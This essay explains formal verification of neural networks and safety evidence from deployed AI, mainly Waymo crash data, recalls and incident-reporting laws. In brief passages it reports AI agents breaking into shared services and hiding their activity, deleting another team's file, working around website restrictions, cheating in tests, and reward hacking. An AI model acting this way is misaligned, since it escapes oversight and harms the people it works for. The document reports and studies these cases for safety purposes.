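A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tested, because researchers reason about the calculation instead of running it. They can prove some properties of neural networks this way, and the method is easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand.

### A proof by hand

Each unit in a neural network adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes the total through a simple function. A very common choice is relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two relu units:

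y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

Tracking the smallest and largest value of each part gives a quick bound on the output. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit lies between 0 and 1. The output must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are sound, meaning that no permitted input can give an output outside them. They are also loose, because the quick method does not account for both units sharing the same inputs. For example, the output can never be −1, because that would require the first unit to be 0, which happens only if both inputs are 0, and the second unit to be 1, which happens only if x₁ is 1.

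Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact range:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the second relu changes nothing, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, the second unit is 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which also lies between 0 and 2.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) reach the two ends, so the true range is 0 to 2.

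Suppose a safety requirement is that the output never falls below −0.7. The quick bounds cannot prove this, even though it is true. A sound method can miss a true requirement in this way, but it never proves a false one. A requirement that the output never exceeds 1.99 is false, and splitting into cases leads to a counterexample such as (1, 1). Only about one random input in 27,000 breaks this requirement, so somebody who tested 1,000 random inputs would have a 96% chance of finding nothing wrong.

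Splitting into cases can become impractical for large networks because every relu unit can be on or off, so each extra unit can double the number of cases. The example needs two cases instead of four only because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. A network with 300 units could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Until 2017, specialised tools could verify only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 hidden units that engineers had built for practical use.

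The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice on inputs between the tested ones.

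Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. It lets units temporarily violate the relu rule and then repairs them, splitting a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the values that other units can take, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
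| The advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft straight ahead | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
| If an aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked | 11 hours |
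| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked | Ran out of time |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | False for 35 networks | 23 hours |

The counterexample in the third row was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table for that input. The developers planned to correct it by retraining. The failures in the last row were acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The error was in the property being checked, which only validation could reveal.

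Widening the range of inputs makes a proof much harder. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. For one input, they proved in six seconds that no change of up to 0.01 could do so. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

Even a successful result has limits. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and this arithmetic rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results. The proofs also cover only the advice, while whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors, the aircraft's response and what the other aircraft does.

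### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, from July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove or refute | Time limit |
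|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone's motion stays stable | Under 30 seconds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings gets the right label | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules like those in the table above | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range does not change the label | 100 seconds |
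| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing chosen pixels, from a single one to the whole image, does not change the label | About 20 minutes |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Like most of the leading tools, it calculates bounds first and splits only where they are too loose, but its bounds are better than the quick ones above because they keep track of the inputs. In the small example, relu(x₁ − x₂) is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, a straight line that touches the relu curve at both ends of its range. Substituting this line gives:

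y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is at least −0.5, so this proves the requirement of −0.7 without any splitting.

The 94% covers only problems that their proposers chose to include, so it is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The people who proposed the vision transformer problems removed images that were too easy and images whose label a known attack could change. They also made the networks unusually shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to solve the problems. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

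Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition included a set of image classifiers trained this way. One, trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label under such changes. For the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

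Verification tools have bugs. In one competition between such tools, the organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one tool, 94 from another and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### The distance to a frontier language model

VGG-16 has more weights than the smallest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, but size is only part of the difficulty. Language models use operations that are more complicated than relu and harder to bound tightly.

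*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes close to a proof about the whole of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. For 50 pieces of text, the researchers calculated whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent the words could alter the model's choice of next word. They certified 40% of the texts against changes of up to 0.002, which is probably much less than the difference between any two words. Their calculation includes a safety factor, which they raised from 1.5 to 2 after checks on samples showed that 1.5 was too small. Because the factor is based on samples, the result is strong test evidence but not a full proof.

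Other researchers verify one piece of a model at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified how closely the simplified networks used to interpret a language model's inner workings match the model itself. They did this layer by layer because verification tools "do not scale yet to the full model". One reason is that standard tools must fit all the weights in one processor's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), who describe this limit in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted methods from AI training to spread the work over several processors.

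A model with a trillion weights would be about 8,000 times the size of this GPT-2. Even a proof about that model's next word would cover only one step of an agent's task. A task can involve many thousands of words, each depending on the words before it and on what the agent's tools return.

Some of the theorems people would like to prove are also false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Even the most honest model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated, so nobody can prove that it never cheats.

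### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, which verifying a network's output does not provide. Its 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that above some level of danger, developers should have to supply a proof of safety or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

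Their proposal has three components. Suppose a driverless car uses a street lined with parked cars, where people may step out without warning.

| Component | What it does | On this street |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes what the system's actions lead to | The brakes act within 0.2 seconds and slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared |
| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are acceptable | The car stops before it reaches anyone who steps out at least 10 metres ahead |
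| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | The stopping distance is under 10 metres at every speed the car may choose |

At speed v, the car needs at most 0.2v + v²/10 metres to stop. That is 9.9 metres at 9 metres per second (32 kilometres an hour) and less at any lower speed. So if the software never exceeds 9 metres per second on this street, the car meets the specification. At 10 metres per second it could need 12 metres, and the proof fails.

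Dalrymple and colleagues outline a much larger version for driving. Their world model would include weather, sensors and the behaviour of other road users, and engineers would learn parts of it from data. The specification would rank the rules of driving by importance, with a shorter list of essential rules for a backup system to follow when conditions fall outside the model.

### How good the world model has to be

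The proof about the parked cars is correct, but on a wet road the brakes may be weaker than the model assumes, so the car can still hit someone. Engineers can measure brakes on wet roads and correct the model. For an agent that sends emails or moves money, the model would have to predict how people and institutions respond, and nobody has a reliable model of that.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions, an error rate of one in 10,000 per action guarantees only a 37% chance of safety, while a rate of one in ten million guarantees 99.9%.

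Somebody still has to establish the world model's error rate. By the rule of three, showing that it is below one in ten million takes 30 million independent checks without an error. The proof therefore moves much of the testing from the AI system to the world model. This can help because developers constantly retrain AI systems, so old tests lose their value, while the physics of braking stays the same. It helps less where people change their behaviour in response to the AI.

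To deal with human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything a person might do, without saying how likely each action is, and that the verifier cover every action on the list. The specification for the parked cars takes this approach. It requires no psychology because it covers anyone who steps out at least 10 metres ahead, for any reason. The drawback is that covering more possibilities makes the car more cautious. If it also had to stop for someone who stepped out one metre ahead, it could not go faster than about 8 kilometres an hour.

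They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing for accidents, which often happen because a system predicts badly. The agent in the build cache test did not need to understand another team's work to delete its file. An AI system may also predict well using weights that nobody can interpret. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally. It cites early results, but this is still a research programme.

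Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world. Testers assume that real use will resemble the tests, often without writing this down. Writing the assumptions into a world model lets engineers, regulators and the public challenge them.

### Defining harm

A collision is easy to define, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to define harmful advice from a chatbot. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system may find ways to score well on that measure while still causing harm, as in reward hacking. A proof could then make matters worse by giving people confidence in a system that meets the wrong requirement.

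One way to specify safety is to define it for the whole system. It is hard to define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but fairly easy to define "the car does not touch anyone" in a model of the street. Another way is to require more than safety needs, for example that an agent changes nothing outside its own folder. This rules out many harmless actions, but engineers can state it precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

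Other approaches to AI safety only partly share the difficulty of defining harm formally. Proponents of formal verification point out that most approaches need some formal target, and developers do need a reward to train a model. But a person who reviews the model's answers can recognise a harmful one without having defined harm beforehand, while a verifier can use only the definition it is given.

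### Proofs about the gatekeeper

Proving that a car's neural network will never choose a speed above 9 metres per second could be extremely hard if its inputs are camera images. Engineers can instead pass its choice through a short program that replaces anything higher with 9. They can then prove that the program's output stays within the limit, whatever the network does. Proponents call a check between an AI system and the world a gatekeeper, and it closely resembles the runtime monitors used in safety engineering. The engineers still need a reliable way to tell the program which street the car is on.

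Dalrymple and colleagues list other narrow uses that could come early, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips with a provable time limit or a remote off switch. Developers could also have an AI system write an ordinary program and a proof that it is correct. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a proof checker as short as a few hundred lines can check the proof.

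A proof's assumptions need monitoring even in narrow cases. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the world still matches the model, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over if it doesn't. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, so that the verifier has to cover less of the future.

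The largest attempt to build on these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, sought teams to apply a gatekeeper AI to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The programme has since changed course because, according to Ammann's updated plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

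Ammann does not report a working gatekeeper for a powerful AI system. The plan's strongest practical evidence is older and concerns conventional software. In a US military research programme, verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to require a lot of expert labour, and more as systems grew. The new tools are meant to reduce that labour.

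### When AI writes the proofs

The labour required is falling quickly. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

AI can now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation. Mathematicians had stated it precisely long before anyone could prove it, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI agent to do no harm.

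Once proofs are easy to produce, developers should be able to verify many more of the ordinary programs around AI models, such as permission systems, test enclosures and backup controllers. But as this becomes routine, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to check those carefully, without a proof to show whether a requirement is missing.

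In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, a useful theorem would have been that nothing an agent does in one run can change what an agent in another run sees. All the runs shared a software service that made this false, so trying to prove it should have exposed the problem before the agents found it. But someone would first have had to think of trying to prove it.

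## Accident records of AI systems in use

Once an AI system is in use, investigators can count its accidents instead of predicting them. To judge its safety, they also need to know how much people have used it, since ten crashes would be a terrible record for one car but an excellent one for a large fleet. Driverless cars have some of the best accident data in AI because the largest US operator publishes both its crashes and its miles. For most other AI systems, outsiders don't know how many accidents there have been or how much the systems have been used.

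### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
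|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had about three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Because there were so few, the true reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

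The figures for human drivers come from police records, which Waymo adjusted to make the comparison fair. It left out freeways because its cars had driven few miles on them. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs.

Crash reporting is the hardest thing to match when comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo must report even minor injuries to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, while people often drive off without telling anyone. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the number of police-reported injury crashes by 0.68. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would appear to have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such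 correction for airbag crashes and still finds 82% fewer, so the correction cannot account for much of the result.

Analysts also have to count the same thing for human drivers and self-driving cars. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo counts vehicles, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. Counting crashes for people but vehicles for Waymo would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

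Waymo's figures include every crash, even those other drivers caused. Its advantage is greatest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169. A careful driver can avoid most collisions at an intersection but can do much less to avoid being hit from behind.

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for deciding whether Waymo's cars make the streets safer than they are now, but a car that beats the average may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

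### A count by the insurers' institute

For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They removed the driverless cars' trivial crashes instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. To do this, they read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous company name. Across all companies, the answer was yes or maybe in 22% of 736 crashes.

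Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

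The Austin figure is almost meaningless, because one fewer crash would have halved it. The overall result is much more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of a 60% to 75% reduction. It also doesn't depend on Waymo having driven mostly in Phoenix, because Waymo's rate is still about 67% lower when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's miles in each city.

The institute's researchers also found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

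The two studies differ most on San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues give human drivers there a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives them 6.71. Correcting the first figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.87. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction brings the two studies' figures within about 2% of each other, so under-reporting does not explain the gap in San Francisco.

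Geography probably explains the difference between the two estimates of the human crash rate. The institute used the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo used local records and weighted them towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's choice is reasonable, because it would be unfair to compare a taxi in a crowded city centre with a commuter in a suburb. Against the institute's corrected figure, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be 64% lower than that of human drivers, not 90%. Switching to that figure reduces the expected number of human crashes by more than two thirds, but Waymo's cars have a clear advantage either way.

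The institute's method has weaknesses of its own. Its researchers had to judge crashes from short accounts that the companies wrote and partly blacked out. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo itself supplied the mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues found 41 comparable crashes for Cruise, one of whose cars had dragged a pedestrian in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed.

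### Deaths

Waymo cars were in no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the institute studied. Human drivers in the same areas were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average over the 50 million miles, and a 33% chance of none.

People have since died in crashes involving Waymos. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* reports that a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025 and killed a man. One of the vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Neither account suggests that the Waymo was at fault. But the statistics for human drivers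 also include crashes in which someone else hit the driver, so a fair comparison has to include such crashes for Waymo too.

Waymo publishes no separate death rate and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. Its category of serious crashes includes deaths, so at most about three of its crashes up to June 2026 were fatal, not counting any for which it could not obtain a police report. This excludes the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city that Waymo's comparison does not cover. At the institute's rate for human drivers, there would have been about six fatal crashes in the same number of miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer over that distance about 15% of the time.

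Six is probably too high for a fair comparison, because human drivers spend more time on fast roads than Waymo's cars do. In the institute's study, only 8% of human drivers' crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 48% of Waymo's. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but the distance is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo's cars probably also kill fewer people, given the large fall in serious injuries, but nobody has measured this yet.

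### Dangerous events without a crash

On November 11, 2026, after these good figures had been made public, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, describes how the problem began. The rest of this account comes from later news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
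|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving for a time |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June 16–29 | | Waymo installed new software in 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways |
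| October 1 to November 9 | Cars entered closed lanes in 11 more events | |
| Early November | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic | |
| November 11 | | California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide |
| November 19 | | Waymo filed two more recalls |

According to Waymo, none of the 11 autumn events caused a collision or an injury, so they would not add to a crash rate. Waymo's comparison would exclude them even if they had, because it leaves out freeways. A low crash rate on city streets therefore does not address a regulator's concern about freeway workers.

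California's Department of Motor Vehicles based its decision on what could have happened. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. If each entry had a 1% chance of killing a worker, the 24 entries in the table would have had a 21% chance of killing at least one. If the chance per entry was only 0.1%, that figure would be about 2%. Nobody knows the real chance per entry, and 24 entries without a death are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

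The department had also seen the June software fail to fix the problem. It was supposed to make the cars better at recognising construction zones and stop them from treating other freeway hazards as more important. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

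One of the November recalls concerns the closed lanes. Waymo had not finished a repair by the end of the month, so it was keeping its cars off freeways, which removes the hazard but leaves riders without freeway service. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet.

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed the recall.

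### The same fault in every car

Recall reports include the manufacturer's estimate of the percentage of vehicles with the defect, which Waymo put at 100% in the June report. Human drivers mostly make different mistakes from one another, and one driver misreading a row of cones doesn't affect how others read it. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day because they all ran the same software, so a fault in that software is a common-cause failure across the fleet.

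An average crash rate can hide this kind of risk. Suppose one fleet of self-driving cars has ten crashes a year, each with a different cause. A second fleet also averages ten a year, but it has 100 crashes on a single day about once every ten years, when something unusual such as a citywide power cut triggers the same fault in every car. The second fleet has a 61% chance of having no crashes in its first five years, even though its average rate is the same. Paoletto mentions that Waymo's cars have stopped at intersections during a power cut.

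A repair can also reach every car quickly. In June, Waymo updated its whole freeway fleet in two weeks, faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers. But an inadequate repair leaves the fault in every car. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the repair was in place.

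Waymo's crash rates combine all the software versions it has used in driverless cars. The company explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The combined rates are a sensible measure of the service's effect on road safety so far, but they are weaker evidence of how safe next month's software will be. If Waymo followed Littlewood's advice to restart the count after each fix, its record would be much shorter, and perhaps too short to be useful for serious injuries.

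New faults also appear as the cars meet new conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes one from May 2026, in which a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Such faults barely affect Waymo's overall figures, because only a tiny part of its 271 million miles was on flooded roads, and most of those 271 million miles were in cities with little rain.

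### Counts without a denominator

For most AI systems, including chatbots and AI agents, the main public records are collections of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects news stories and other reports of alleged harm or near harm involving AI. People can submit reports, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds news stories automatically and uses AI to sort them into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which harm could plausibly have occurred.

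These collections are useful for finding out what can go wrong. A hospital that is considering an AI system can look up how similar systems have failed elsewhere, and a team that is starting a hazard analysis can check its list against real cases. They cannot show how often things go wrong, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

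The figures in this example are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people give to AI agents | 100 million | 400 million |
| Harms per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 15% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 |

Recorded incidents tripled, total harm doubled, and the risk per task halved. Someone who saw only the last row could not tell which of these had happened. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because journalists may have lost interest in a familiar kind of failure.

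News coverage favours failures that make good video, such as a driverless car trying to overtake the police, over less visible ones, such as a scheduling program that gives thousands of workers slightly worse shifts. Those workers may not know that AI was involved.

AI incidents also have no natural unit to count. The OECD monitor's entry *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) covers a recall made after robotaxis drove into construction zones at least 13 separate times. The fault was present in 3,871 cars, so this could be counted as one incident, 13 or thousands. AI wrote the entry's summary, and the site warns readers not to present its information as the official view of the OECD.

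Developers of AI agents could supply part of the missing data. They know how many tasks their agents carry out, as Waymo knows its miles, and publishing those numbers would make it possible to estimate at least rough accident rates. But a task can range from a single web search to a week of programming with access to a company's bank account, so a rate per task would mean little unless developers also sorted tasks by length and by what the agent was able to damage. They would still have to find the harms. A car's sensors record a collision, but when an agent deletes the wrong file, the owner may not notice for months.

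### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a clearance from air traffic control allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

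The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of dangerous events, including their own mistakes. NASA runs the system because people are reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA usually does not penalise people who broke a rule by accident and reported the event within ten days.

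Near misses provide evidence much faster than accidents. Suppose an airline has one accident a year on average and 100 near misses from the same causes, and a new procedure halves both. The airline would then have a 61% chance of a year without an accident, compared with 37% under the old procedure, so one such year would be weak evidence that the new procedure works. A fall from 100 near misses to about 50 would be far too large to be chance. This method works only if the near misses share causes with the accidents and people report them as diligently as before. Voluntary reports have the same weakness as AI incident databases, in that a rise may come from more danger or only from more honest reporting.

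Anthropic's October 2026 account of what Claude had done on other people's websites resembles a near-miss report. In it, Anthropic told other developers about a kind of failure, working around restrictions, before that failure had done serious damage. But Anthropic published under its own name and got bad headlines, which any developer that found the same behaviour and said nothing avoided. The aviation system removes most of that disadvantage by keeping reporters anonymous. Anonymity would be harder in AI because there are few large developers and the details of an incident might identify the company.

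Aviation also has investigators who work for neither the airline nor the regulator. The NTSB can obtain records, question staff and publish its findings, but it cannot fine anyone or make rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend. It also investigates driverless car accidents. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the NTSB and NHTSA each opened an investigation, although the child's injuries were minor.

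No public body has a comparable role for AI agents. In 2026, METR called for root-cause investigations of AI incidents, which examine why an event was possible as well as what happened. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash did this for a driverless car. METR's own investigation at OpenAI dealt mostly with the agents' behaviour. An investigator with the legal power to question staff would have had a better chance of finding out why they restarted the tests.

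### What the law requires companies to report

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds:

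- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

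The first three kinds require harm, mostly physical. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not count. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could count only as the fourth kind. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' attempts to hide their activity amounted to deceiving OpenAI, and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to choose whom to hire. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

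| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most other serious incidents | 15 days |

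The EU Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires that harm has occurred, so it leaves out near misses. A law modelled on aviation would cover an agent that got out of its test environment and was stopped before it caused harm. Such a law would need a threshold for reporting, because agents constantly run into blocked websites and refused permissions, and a regulator that received every case would learn very little. Waymo's freeway events suggest one workable rule, requiring a report whenever a system enters a place that its developer had said it would stay out of. Investigators can check whether that happened even if nobody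 was hurt.

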